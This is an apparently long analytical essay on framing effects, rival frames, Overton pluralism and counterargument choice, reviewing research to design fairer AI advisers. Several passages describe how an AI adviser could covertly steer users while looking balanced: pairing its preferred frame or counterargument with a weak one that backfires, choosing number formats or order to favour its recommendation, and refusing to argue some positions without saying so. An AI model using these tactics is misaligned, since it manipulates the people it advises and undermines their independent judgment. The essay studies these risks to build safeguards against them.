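Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, found a result closer to the students'. They showed 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia graphs of survival over time, graphs of deaths over time, or both. People who saw only the mortality graphs understood the information less well than the other two groups and, as Peng and colleagues report, were less willing to choose preventive surgery. Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein (1999) studied life-expectancy lotteries, which are gambles over how many years a patient will live, and found that choices under dual framing differed from choices under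 either frame alone.

These results don't show that the combined version always has the same effect as one frame or the other. For the students giving advice, the midpoint between the two single wordings was 2.79. The combined group's 3.03 is higher, but with 63 to 75 students per group and widely scattered answers, the difference could be chance. The texts also weren't properly matched. The survival and combined versions both said that 40 surgery patients and 20 radiation patients were alive after five years. The mortality version said that 50 patients died from surgery and "10 of the 50 survivors" died later, so readers had to work out that 60 surgery patients had died, compared with 80 radiation patients. This may be why the combined version's effect was closer to that of the survival wording.

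The match in the Geneva survey could be a coincidence, because the combined version also included the statement that deaths fell by a third. Shown alone, that statement led 93.8 percent of doctors and 89.3 percent of patients to rate the new drug as more effective. The three single versions average 71.3 percent for doctors and 69.3 percent for patients, very close to the combined version's results. Respondents may have given some weight to everything they read rather than adopting the mortality frame.

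The Geneva researchers used the combined version as their standard and concluded that absolute risks were the least biased single format. Using that standard assumes that adding formats brings people closer to an unbiased judgment. If they had left out the relative figure, their standard might have been lower and a different format might have looked least biased.

A designer should therefore not call the combined version neutral just because it contains both wordings. It can still make people's choices depend less on the adviser. If two advisers with opposite leanings have to use the same combined text, they can no longer steer their clients toward different choices by choosing between survival and mortality figures. Any influence the text itself has on both groups would remain.

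The wording can also affect the adviser. The students who chose for themselves showed no significant framing effect, while those who gave advice differed by 1.25 points between survival and mortality wording. Peng and colleagues suggest that people think more abstractly about other people's choices and so rely more on how those choices are presented. The Geneva survey is evidence against a general difference, since framing affected doctors and patients about equally, though none of them was advising anyone. Either way, an adviser should restate the figures it receives in both gain and loss terms before it forms a recommendation, not just before it passes them on.

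### Whether complete descriptions remove the frame gap

Gigerenzer writes that framing effects tend to disappear when people have full information, and he cites three studies of problems like the disease problem.

A 2001 experiment by James Druckman, which Kühberger describes, also supports him. Druckman told people that under the certain program, "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. But he had added both the missing number and the missing verb, so it is unclear which made the difference.

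Later experiments supplied the missing numbers without mixing gain and loss verbs. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou wrote nine gain versions and nine loss versions of a choice, varying whether they gave the good side, the bad side or both sides of each option. Pairing every gain version with every loss version makes 81 comparisons. They tested these in 2024 with 906 people online and 521 students, and found that different pairings could enlarge, remove or reverse the usual framing effect.

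In the complete gain version, 200 people are saved and 400 are not saved. In the complete loss version, 200 people do not die and 400 die. The risky option gets the same treatment, with both of its possible results. Earlier studies had usually found no frame gap between such versions, but DeKay and Dou found one. Only 97 people had read complete descriptions, so DeKay repeated the experiment with 477 of them, in a sample that resembled American adults in most respects except education. The table shows how often people chose the risky option:

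| | Gain version | Loss version | Frame gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard descriptions | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Complete descriptions | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |

With complete descriptions, the odds of choosing the risky option were 1.84 times as high in the loss version as in the gain version (95 percent confidence interval 1.34 to 2.53). The difference was statistically significant in three of the four scenarios, and it appeared whether the certain or the risky option came first.

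Completing the descriptions removed more than half of the gap, and nearly all of the change came from people who read the loss version. Here too, fuller information did not bring people to a midpoint.

DeKay notes that the earlier studies typically had fewer than 100 people reading complete descriptions. If the true shares are 25 and 35 percent, a study with 50 people per version and one choice each would detect the difference only about one time in five. The earlier studies also used other scenarios and mostly took place in other countries, so small samples may not be the only reason they found no difference. But several small studies with that result are weak evidence against a ten-point gap.

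A gap between the gain and loss versions can remain even when both contain all the numbers, although DeKay's scoring method predicts none. The method scores a description +1 if it gives only the good side of an option, −1 if only the bad side and 0 if both. Subtracting the certain option's score from the risky option's predicts how attractive the risk will look. In the standard gain version, the risky option scores 0 and the certain one +1, so the result is −1 and people avoid the risk. In the standard loss version, the certain option scores −1, so the result is +1. With complete descriptions, the result is 0 in both versions.

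The prediction improves if we assume that "400 people are not saved" sounds less bad than "nobody is saved". The certain option then has the milder drawback in the gain version. In the loss version, "200 people do not die" sounds less good than "nobody dies", which makes the risky option look better. DeKay weakened the scores of such negative phrases by a factor f, which he estimated at 0.61. The model then predicts that the gap between complete versions will be 1 − f, or 39 percent, of the standard gap. With both gaps measured in percentage points, the actual figure was 42 percent. DeKay had not planned this model before collecting the data, but it also fitted the two samples from 2024 better than the other models of the same family.

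If this explanation is right, the adviser can improve on the complete versions in these experiments by using both "survive" and "die" for every outcome, as in the rewritten choices above. Druckman's result also suggests this, though he used both verbs only for the certain option. None of these studies tested a version that used both verbs for every outcome, so that wording may still influence the choice.

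In Gigerenzer's own example, 90 percent of heart patients are alive after surgery and 10 percent are dead. This wording already combines the gain and the loss, so there are no separate versions to compare. The remaining gap in DeKay's experiment therefore doesn't refute Gigerenzer's advice, though it does show that a message can contain all the numbers without being neutral.

Fuller information can also help after a one-sided introduction. In *Framing options as choice or opportunity*, Abhyankar, Summers and colleagues asked 124 healthy women to imagine having breast cancer. Some first heard about an opportunity to join a clinical trial, some about an opportunity to leave one, and some about a choice between the trial and standard treatment. Mentioning only the trial made women less likely to choose standard treatment at first. All the women then saw detailed information on both options side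 by side. Sixteen percent changed their minds, and the groups' final decisions did not differ. With about 40 women in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the initial bias had at least become much harder to detect.

### What the adviser still has to choose

"Ninety live and ten die" still puts one outcome first. An adviser that chooses the order after forming a recommendation can lead with whichever number supports it. A designer can prevent this by fixing the order in advance or randomizing it for each user. DeKay used both orders, so the remaining gap was not due to always putting the same outcome first.

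The choice between absolute and relative risk probably matters more. In the Geneva survey's imaginary trial, deaths fall from 6 in 100 to 4 in 100. That is an absolute reduction of 2 percentage points and a relative reduction of a third (2 ÷ 6). A doctor can also give the number needed to treat, which is 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 patients for each death prevented.

Relative figures can't give matching gain and loss descriptions of the same change. A fall in deaths from 6 to 4 percent is a 33 percent reduction, but the same change raises survival from 94 to 96 percent, an increase of only about 2 percent. The absolute change is two percentage points either way, so an adviser who wants to describe a benefit in both directions has a good reason to use absolute numbers.

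Patients respond strongly to how a risk is expressed. *What do we know about communicating risk?* describes a study in which people with high blood pressure rarely refused treatment after reading the relative reduction in risk. Refusals rose to 23 percent with the absolute reduction and 32 percent with the number needed to treat. Relative figures also make harms seem larger. For *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004) asked 952 Michigan adults by telephone whether they would recommend to a friend a drug that prevents a bone disease. People were more put off by the drug's added risk of breast cancer when the increase was given in relative terms.

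An adviser can exploit this by using a different format for each side. For example, a drug might cut deaths from 6 to 4 in 100 and raise serious bleeding from 1 to 2 in 100. A supporter can say it cuts deaths by a third and causes one extra case of serious bleeding per 100 patients. An opponent can say it prevents two deaths per 100 patients and doubles the risk of serious bleeding. Both accurately state a benefit and a harm, so the matching rule has to cover the format of the numbers as well as the words.

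A sensible default is to give counts of survivors and deaths out of 100, rather than every format at once. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* (van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2003 experiment in which people were more confused when they saw four ways of expressing a treatment's benefit together than when they saw one. If the user has read that a drug "cuts deaths by a third", the adviser can explain which two counts that figure comes from.

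Some people will not want the combined version. In another study in the same review, 25 of 26 cancer patients preferred positive framing and one preferred a mixture. An adviser can offer to show survival figures alone, as long as it says that mortality figures are also available and makes the offer whether or not survival figures favor its recommendation. The patient then chooses the frame, though it may still affect the decision. The evidence that patients decide better with both versions is less clear than the frequent advice to use them suggests. *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease*, a review of research on kidney patients, found two decision aids that combined positive and negative framing, but no report of how the combination affected their users.

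## Setting rival ways of seeing an issue side by side

A patient who hears that 90 percent of people survive an operation can work out that 10 percent die. An emphasis frame has no single counterpart that can be calculated this way. If an adviser describes a planned rally by an extremist group as a matter of free speech, the rival frame might be public safety, the dignity of the people the group attacks, the cost of policing, or whether the city treats all groups alike. None of these follows logically from the first frame, so someone, usually the adviser, has to choose among them.

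An adviser has more room to steer people when choosing rival framings of an issue than when presenting a statistic. Under a rule to always show a second frame, it can still pair free speech with either public safety or traffic delays, and the two pairings will probably lead people to different conclusions.

### How much emphasis moves people

Amsalem and Zoizner (2022), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing with 64,083 participants. Framing moved attitudes by 0.41 standard deviations but behavior by only 0.11. When people also encountered a competing frame, the effect on attitudes fell to 0.18.

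Competition between frames may not explain the whole drop from 0.41 to 0.18, because the two figures come from partly different experiments on different issues. The 0.18 is also an average across several designs. Some experiments put both frames in one text, some show a frame and then its rival days later, and some deliberately pair a strong frame with a weak one. The average could combine no net effect from evenly matched frames in one text with a large effect from badly matched ones, so it doesn't show which pairings cancel out, which a designer needs to know.

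### When frames cancel and when one wins

Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, objected that framing researchers almost always showed people only one side, whereas in politics each side attacks the other's frame. In one survey experiment, they asked Americans whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. 85 percent were in favor when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, compared with 45 percent when it began with the risk of violence. Another experiment described government spending on the poor either as a chance for people to get ahead or as a cause of higher taxes.

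In both experiments, people who were given a single frame moved toward the side it favored, including many whose general values favored the other side. Respondents who got both frames in the same question gave answers that followed their values more closely. Those who put order before freedom tended to oppose the rally, and those who put freedom first tended to favor allowing it. Sniderman and Theriault concluded that competition between frames helps people work out which side fits their principles.

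But their frames were all familiar and roughly equal in appeal. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) varied the strength of the frames. They first had people rate how effective various frames were, and called the highly rated ones strong and the others weak. On a proposal to limit a city's growth, the strong frames were protecting open space (for) and the economic cost (against). The weak ones were building stronger communities (for) and the claim that voters don't know enough to decide such matters (against). Participants then read different combinations of frames, and Chong and Druckman compared their opinions with those of people who had read none.

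Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly canceled out, leaving opinion close to that of people who saw no frame. When a strong frame met a weak one, opinion moved toward the strong one, and repeating the weak frame did little to change that. A weak frame could even backfire. People who read it alongside a strong opposing frame moved further toward the strong frame's side than people who read the strong frame alone, probably because people who compare the two take a poor argument as a sign that its side has nothing better.

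This last result is a serious problem for using rival frames as a safeguard. Suppose two advisers with opposite leanings each move their clients 10 points with a single strong frame, so the adviser gap is 20. A rule then requires both to show a rival frame. Each picks a weak one, which backfires, and their clients move 12 points instead. The gap grows to 24, even though both advisers followed the rule and their answers look balanced.

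In these experiments, a strong frame is one that people find persuasive, whether or not it is true or relevant. A frame can be strong because it plays on fear or prejudice, so the stronger frame is not necessarily the better argument. Testing frames on people from each side of an issue before using them would help a designer catch a weak rival frame, but it would not show which frames people should find persuasive.

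Familiar frames tend to rally a position's supporters but seldom convince its opponents, while a frame that rearranges the alternatives can attract people from the other side. An adviser that presents only the two standard slogans may therefore show people nothing they haven't already discounted.

### Time between frames

Competing frames seem to cancel out only when they arrive together. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments in which participants received competing messages either at once or separately. Messages that arrived at the same time neutralized each other. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who evaluated the messages deliberately as they read held on to their initial opinion and gave more weight to the earlier message.

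The first frame also gains an advantage when people choose what to read. In an experiment about health care policy where participants chose their own information over time, they stuck to the opinions they had formed from the first frame and rejected later frames. Conversations with an AI adviser are somewhat similar, because the user decides what to ask next.

An adviser should therefore present rival frames in the same answer. If it only offers the other side "if you'd like to hear it", the user sees one frame and may form a view without ever asking for the other. If the user returns to the question a month later, the adviser should restate both frames, because if it mentions only one, that one will tend to count for more.

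### Back to their own values, or somewhere else

Ideally, seeing competing frames frees people to apply the values they already have. But they may instead adopt whichever frame is stronger, or end up in the middle because they can't decide. Averages alone can't show which of these happened. Suppose half of people put freedom first, half put order first, and 60 percent overall would allow the rally after reading both frames. That could be 90 percent of the freedom group and 30 percent of the order group, or 60 percent of each. Only the first pattern suggests that people used their values.

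Sniderman and Theriault did check people's answers against their values, so their result is good evidence that people don't all drift to the middle. Chong and Druckman's result is equally good evidence that the stronger frame wins when the two are unevenly matched. These findings are compatible, because people seem to fall back on their values when neither frame is much stronger, and an adviser can prevent that by choosing a weak rival frame. Bringing opinion close to that of an unframed group is also a modest achievement, since people in that group already had frames from friends and the news.

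The hopeful reading also runs into difficulty when both sides appeal to the same value. *Value Poaching* (Nelson, Lecheler and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 503 people on a controversy over extreme anti-immigrant speech. Supporters and opponents of the speech both based their case on free expression and democracy. Someone who cares most about free expression can't settle such a dispute by asking which side is for it. They have to work out what free expression requires, and their existing values may not be enough to decide that. An adviser that labels one frame "freedom" and the other "safety" can hide this problem by assigning a shared value to only one side.

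### Overton pluralism as a way to choose the set

A designer who doesn't want the adviser to choose which rival views to present can require it to cover every reasonable one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, political science's term for the ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. They count an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would accept it. The window for a question is the set of all reasonable answers, and an Overton-pluralistic response presents or combines all of them.

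Sorensen and colleagues propose presenting a range of reasonable answers when people ask for advice, because language models often give opinionated and inconsistent advice that affects people's judgments. They warn that a badly chosen range could create false balance. To address this, they suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that language models did this poorly.

Training may already push models somewhat in this direction. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, a 2024 study, found that training a raw language model to be an assistant makes its answers longer, and that each answer combines what the raw model would have spread over several. Developers can also train for breadth directly. According to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), small models trained this way beat larger models that had only been told to be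 pluralistic, with shorter answers.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how much of the Overton window models cover. They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions in their own words and voted on other people's answers, and the researchers used these votes to group people with similar views. Each person also rated, from 1 to 5, how far each of eight language models' answers represented their perspective. A model counted as covering a viewpoint if the group holding it gave an average rating of at least 4. Like the test for a good steelman, this measure relies on the judgment of people who hold the view.

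The score for a question is the number of viewpoints an answer covers divided by the number found. On gun control, participants split into six groups. An answer that satisfies only the 61 percent who want stricter laws and the 5 percent with a mixed position scores 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. A weighted score, which weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it, is 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66.

The eight models covered 39 percent of viewpoints on average, and the best, DeepSeek V3, covered 42 percent. Taking the best answer from any of the models for each viewpoint would have raised coverage to only 69 percent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages are out of date, but the method can be used on newer ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also built an automated version in which another model predicts people's ratings, and it ranked the models in close to the same order as the human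 ratings did.

The two scores can differ widely. On a question about gay conversion therapy, three models satisfied two of the 13 groups, a score of 0.15, but those two groups contained 82 percent of participants. On whether Russia is an ally, three models satisfied four of eight groups, a score of 0.50, but those four groups contained only 7 percent of participants. Each question had about 60 respondents, so 7 percent is about four people, or one per group. The unweighted score therefore counts some individuals as separate viewpoints, which is hard to reconcile with "significant swaths of the population". A designer should check both scores and distrust a high unweighted score that comes from many tiny groups.

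Covering more viewpoints may also make a model look less neutral. Across seven models and 15 political questions, the models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more politically slanted to people in a separate study (r = −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality). With only seven models, this could easily be chance. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most views.

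Coverage alone also rewards padding. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Wu and Bodhwani pair it with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people really hold. If the window has six views and an answer gives five, of which four are in the window, coverage is 4 ÷ 6, or 67 percent, and validity is 4 ÷ 5, or 80 percent. Inventing a silly objection to seem broad-minded would lower an adviser's validity score. This offers some protection against weak rival views that backfire, but an adviser can still present a widely held view weakly.

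Users can also narrow the set of framings they see by stating an opinion. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, broke people's written discussions into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. People who state an opinion are therefore likely to see fewer rival views, though they might gain the most from seeing them. One fix is to remove the user's opinion from the question before the adviser lists the frames.

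None of these measures tests whether people's conclusions depend less on the adviser. A response can cover every viewpoint and still steer people by its tone or by giving one side more space.

### Who decides what is reasonable

A survey, a panel of experts or a developer can set the window, and Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to add restrictions, for safety for instance. The model may add more. In *POW* (2025), an audit of the political positions that language models would argue for, most models were unwilling or unable to argue for authoritarian positions of the left or the right. Most would argue for left-liberal positions, including fairly extreme ones. Some refusals may be defensible, but a user who asks for the full range of positions gets only those the model will argue for, and doesn't learn where its limits are.

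The choice of population matters as much. Poole-Dayan and colleagues surveyed only Americans, so their Overton window for a question about religion or family would not fit a user in Jakarta. Wu and Bodhwani searched research available up to October 14, 2026, and found four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria. All four used one undivided population rather than identifying which views are reasonable within a particular country or social group. Wu and Bodhwani want datasets to record who proposed each view and who judged it defensible. They also want researchers to look for perspectives that models commonly leave out, since even a very diverse group of raters can judge only the views they are shown.

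*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of who is supposed to find a view reasonable, and recommends attaching views to social roles instead of listing them as anonymous alternatives. A model that says "A nurse on a night ward might put it this way" tells the user where the view comes from. But the model can misrepresent what a nurse would think, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that models asked to speak for a group may fall back on stereotypes.

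For moral questions, a deeper problem is that popularity is a poor test of whether a view deserves attention. When Jeremy Bentham argued in the 1780s that the suffering of animals matters morally, few people would have agreed with him. Sorensen and colleagues' definition could still admit such a view through "suggestive evidence", but it is unclear what counts as evidence for a moral claim. An adviser that drew its frames only from current opinion would help users understand what people around them believe, but it would be less useful for discovering where those beliefs are wrong, which is the point of a long moral reflection. One remedy is to reserve a place for a view with few supporters but a serious argument, and to tell the user that it was included for this reason.

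### Editing the traits of future generations

Suppose someone asks an adviser, "Should people be allowed to edit the genes of future generations?" The adviser could begin with the suffering that editing might prevent. Some children inherit Huntington's disease, which destroys the brain in adulthood, and editing an embryo might spare them and all their descendants. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that parents choosing among possible children should select the one they expect to have the best life, and this argument extends easily from selecting to editing. This framing draws attention to the sick child and away from the fact that most couples at risk can already avoid passing on such a disease by testing embryos and implanting an unaffected one, so fewer cases require editing than it seems. It also makes "the best life" sound like something a clinic can measure.

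In a second frame, the issue is equality. If editing is expensive, rich families could buy advantages that their descendants inherit along with the money. This frame focuses on the whole society rather than one child, and on who gets an edit rather than whether the edit is good. It leaves out that people are already born with unequal health and talent, and that a public health service could offer edits to everyone. Someone who sees only this frame might conclude that free provision would resolve the issue.

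The third frame starts from the child's freedom. In *The Future of Human Nature*, Jürgen Habermas argues that people who learn that someone else designed their traits may no longer be able to see their lives as their own. This frame highlights the relationship between designer and designed, which the other two leave out. But it draws attention away from the fact that nobody chooses their genes, and that parents also shape children through upbringing in ways that are hard to undo. Habermas makes an exception for preventing grave diseases, because he thinks we can assume the child would agree. An adviser that leaves out this exception makes his view easier to reject.

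Supporters of editing also appeal to freedom, specifically parents' freedom to decide about their families. So the adviser shouldn't call the third frame "the freedom argument", but should say whose freedom is at stake in each case.

An adviser could truthfully say that it had shown a rival frame even if it had chosen a weak one. An adviser that favors gene editing could set the case of Huntington's disease against a remark about playing God, while one that opposes it could set Habermas's argument against a wish for taller children. To prevent this, a designer can fix the frames before the adviser forms a view and have people on each side confirm that the adviser has stated theirs fairly.

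The adviser should then look for what the three frames share. All three assume that the edits would work, which is more plausible for diseases caused by a single gene than for intelligence, which depends on thousands of genetic differences with tiny effects. All three leave out people who live with the conditions that parents might remove, some of whom see the practice as a judgment on their own lives. The word "allowed" also suggests a single yes or no, although all three frames could support a law that permits edits against serious disease and forbids all others.

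## Choosing the strongest counterargument

An adviser that has to present an opposing argument can pick a weak one, just as it can pair its preferred framing with a weak alternative. Requiring the strongest opposing argument may not prevent this, because "strongest" has at least four meanings, and a different argument may be strongest under each.

### Four meanings of "strongest"

Suppose a woman asks an adviser whether the law should let doctors help people die. The adviser says it should, for adults whom two doctors expect to die within six months, because people should be free to decide how their lives end. The woman is not religious. Doctors once gave her mother three months to live, but her mother lived another six years.

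The argument that doctors misjudge how long patients have left is the most likely to persuade this reader, because it will remind her of her mother. But it is a modest objection to the law, since it supports stricter checks at least as well as it supports a ban.

The logically best argument is the one whose premises are most plausible and best support its conclusion, whoever is listening. One candidate against legalising assisted dying comes from the philosopher David Velleman, who argued in 1992 that a new option can harm people even if they would choose wisely. Once dying patients can legally ask for help to die, staying alive becomes a choice that they may feel they have to justify to the relatives who look after them. The argument doesn't depend on religious premises, greedy heirs or medical mistakes.

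The argument most damaging to the advice is that the adviser's reason doesn't support the six-month limit. If people should be free to decide how their lives end, someone who faces thirty years of severe pain has at least as good a claim as someone with six months left. The adviser must give up either the limit or the reason. But this is hardly a case for a ban, and someone who wants a more permissive law could make the same objection.

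The argument that opponents would most readily accept as their own is probably that intentionally killing an innocent person is wrong, even at that person's request. Many religious opponents start from this principle, but the woman who asked may find it unconvincing.

An adviser that is free to choose what "strongest" means can therefore choose a meaning that produces an argument its user will reject. It could truthfully tell this woman that many opponents care most about the wrongness of killing, and she might become more confident in the advice.

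Of these aims, persuading the particular reader is the worst for a safeguard. The adviser would have to find out what moves her and use it, which is the kind of influence the safeguard is supposed to reduce. It would also have little reason to avoid bad arguments, since inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones in debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Someone about to act on a recommendation most needs the objection that would do it the most damage, while someone trying to understand a dispute needs the arguments its participants accept. Logical quality matters to both, but it can be disputed. For example, philosophers disagree about which argument against assisted dying is best, so an adviser that names one as the best is relying on its own judgment.

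### Steelmanning and the ideological Turing test

A steelman is a strong version of an opponent's view, the opposite of a straw man, which is a weak version that is easy to refute. People often use "steelman" for any improved version of the view, even one its holders would not accept, and critics mostly object to this looser practice.

The bloggers Ozy Brennan and Rob Bensinger have warned that people who steelman their opponents' view tend to replace it with one they like better. A secular adviser asked for the case against assisted dying might turn "killing is wrong" into a worry about pressure on disabled people. Some opponents do worry about that, but a Catholic opponent might still object even if nobody felt pressured, and a user who heard only the adviser's version would not understand her view.

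How many opponents hold a counterargument arguably matters less if the user wants to know whether the advice is right. Velleman's argument would then be worth hearing even if few opponents have thought of it. Bensinger accepts steelmanning for this purpose and objects mainly to treating it as a way of understanding people. An adviser can serve both purposes by saying whose argument it is giving and how common it is.

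Critics also complain that steelmanning makes bad views look better than they are. Users who see only the most polished case for a position may overestimate how well its supporters usually argue. A defender can answer that a view may be true even if most of its supporters argue badly. This answer works better for disputed values than for settled facts, where a polished case for the wrong side can create false balance.

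People may also be bad at arguing for views they reject. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that people have to hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them, not only from their own teachers. An AI adviser can't bring a believer into every conversation, but its designer can test whether believers can tell its statements of their view from their own.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed this kind of test in 2011 and named it the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. In a typical version, people who hold a view read statements of it, some by fellow believers and some by outsiders, and guess which are genuine. An outsider passes if the judges accept their statements as genuine about as often as they accept believers' statements. An adviser does well if the judges accept 72 percent of its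 statements and 75 percent of the believers'. If they accept only 40 percent of its statements, it has probably missed something that believers care about.

This test is good at catching caricatures but poor at finding strong arguments. Most believers' arguments are often ordinary, so a language model could pass by repeating them in the same vocabulary and tone. Judges might also reject an unusually good argument because nobody they know would make it, and religious judges could easily reject Velleman's for that reason. Passing shows that an adviser can state a view well, but not that it will do so just after recommending the opposite.

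Under Anthropic's standard for steelmanning, Claude should pass this test. The automated evaluation Anthropic published with that standard doesn't measure whether Claude passes, because the graders are AI models that compare answers, not people who hold the views.

### How a weak counterargument helps the adviser

A weak argument for a claim can leave people less convinced of the claim than no argument would. The psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported this in 2011 and called it the weak evidence effect. In one example (Brown University, 2011), participants read that widespread use of hybrid and electric cars could reduce carbon emissions, and some also read that the Senate had passed a $250 tax credit for buyers. They all then judged how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric in 2025. Those who had read about the tax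 credit gave lower estimates, even though other people who saw the tax credit by itself rated it as evidence for wider use.

*Perceiving Speaker's Certainty* (Fang and Li, 2025) quotes another of the questions, about how likely Afghanistan was to have a stable government in five years. People gave lower estimates after reading that the European Union had pledged 9,000 troops. The effect also appeared when money was at stake. Participants chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives in 2010. They were less willing to bet on a Republican win if they had read that a Republican in a close race had received an endorsement.

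Fernbach and colleagues think people concentrate on the cause they have just read about and forget other causes. A reader who hasn't read about the $250 tax credit might think of fuel prices or better batteries, but one who has wonders whether the credit would change anyone's mind.

Another explanation is that readers expect a speaker to use the best evidence available, so weak evidence suggests that nothing better exists. Commenters proposed this in *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, an online discussion of the study, although Fernbach and colleagues had reported that their second experiment ruled it out. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins found in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (2022) that such expectations do matter in at least one setting.

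Barnett and colleagues had 723 people judge whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, averaged more or less than five inches. A contestant who could see the sticks and stood to gain from one of the two verdicts revealed a single stick. A six-inch stick, for example, was weak evidence for the verdict "longer". Participants had already said which stick they expected a contestant to show. Weak evidence backfired among the two-thirds who expected the most favorable stick. Their belief in the contestant's side averaged 34.7 on a 100-point scale where 50 is neutral, compared with 50.1 among the others. The study did not assign these expectations at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

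Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how this reaction can be reasonable. Suppose the woman who asked about assisted dying thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its opponents have a strong argument. She assumes that if one exists, the adviser would offer her a feeble one only 10 percent of the time, and that if none exists, it would always have to. After she reads a feeble argument, the probability that a strong one exists is

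(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.09.

One bad counterargument has cut her estimate from 50 to 9 percent because she trusts the adviser to look for a good one. An adviser that introduces its choice as "the strongest case against my view" encourages that trust and also looks fair.

Sloman drew a similar lesson about politics, where one way to undermine an opposing position is to emphasize its weakest argument. A suspicious user might resist this tactic, because an adviser that favors a conclusion has a reason to choose a weak counterargument. Users who trust the adviser most are most at risk. However, none of these experiments tested an adviser arguing against its own recommendation, so the size of the effect in that case is unknown. A weak counterargument may also make people more resistant to better ones they encounter later.

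An adviser also should not surround a strong objection with weak ones. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* describes a common finding that adding weak support to very strong support makes people believe a claim less.

### Which arguments language models emphasize

In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) define argument salience as the emphasis a response gives each argument through space, position and confidence. They asked eight language models neutral questions about 28 contested topics, including homeschooling, school uniforms and capital punishment. Each model answered each question five times with no length limit and five times at each limit of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words. Two models refused some questions about prostitution or choosing a baby's sex, which left 6,645 of 6,720 possible responses.

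The researchers compared the responses with an existing list of 243 arguments, 127 for the 28 proposals and 116 against. A professional debater had written the list to summarize arguments from crowd workers. The researchers used another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to classify whether each response asserted each argument, raised it only to dismiss it, or left it out. The model agreed with two human annotators slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

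Coverage is the share of listed arguments that a model asserts. Let p(a) be the share of the five responses that assert argument a. The researchers average p(a) over the arguments on each topic, and then average over topics:

coverage = (1/|T|) Σₜ (1/|Aₜ|) Σₐ p(a)

Here |T| is the number of topics and |Aₜ| is the number of arguments listed for topic t. Assisted suicide has ten listed arguments. A model that asserts three of them in all five of its responses and a fourth in two has a coverage of (3 + 0.4) ÷ 10, or 34 percent, on that topic.

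Priority measures which arguments a model keeps when space is short, using only the limits from 50 to 200 words. An argument scores:

- 3 points ("core") if p(a) is at least 0.5 at every length
- 2 points ("contextual") if p(a) is at least 0.5 at some lengths but not others
- 1 point ("marginal") if it appears at least once but p(a) never reaches 0.5
- 0 points ("absent") if it never appears

Elaboration is the share of a response's words that develop an argument. Words that express one argument count fully toward it, and a passage that expresses several is split equally between them:

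S(a) = d(a) + Σₛ len(s)/n(s)

λ(a) = S(a)/W

Here d(a) is the number of words that express only argument a, len(s) is the length of a shared passage s, n(s) is the number of arguments s expresses, and W is the length of the whole response. If a 200-word response has 30 words about relieving suffering and a 12-word clause about both suffering and dignity, the argument about suffering is assigned 30 + 12/2 = 36 words, or 18 percent of the response.

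To measure political lean, the researchers labeled the two sides of a topic as libertarian and authoritarian, or as economically left and right, where those labels fit. They calculated a tilt for each measure by counting libertarian or left arguments as positive and authoritarian or right arguments as negative. The list is slightly uneven, so a model that treated every argument alike would still have a small tilt.

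| | Social tilt (libertarian +) | Economic tilt (left +) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of all listed arguments | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Priority, average of eight models | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Elaboration, average of eight models | 0.23 | 0.31 |

All eight models leaned libertarian and left on coverage, priority and elaboration, with the partial exception of Grok 4, whose economic tilt on coverage was slightly smaller than equal treatment would produce. On social topics, 62.5 percent of responses opened with a libertarian argument. Responses that opened with an authoritarian argument dismissed it 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent for those that opened with a libertarian one.

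Coverage rose with length but never exceeded 58.4 percent, even with a limit of 1,000 words. Models often wrote much less than that limit allowed, with averages ranging from 280 words for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the shorter limits, 26 to 35 percent of the listed arguments never appeared in any of a model's responses.

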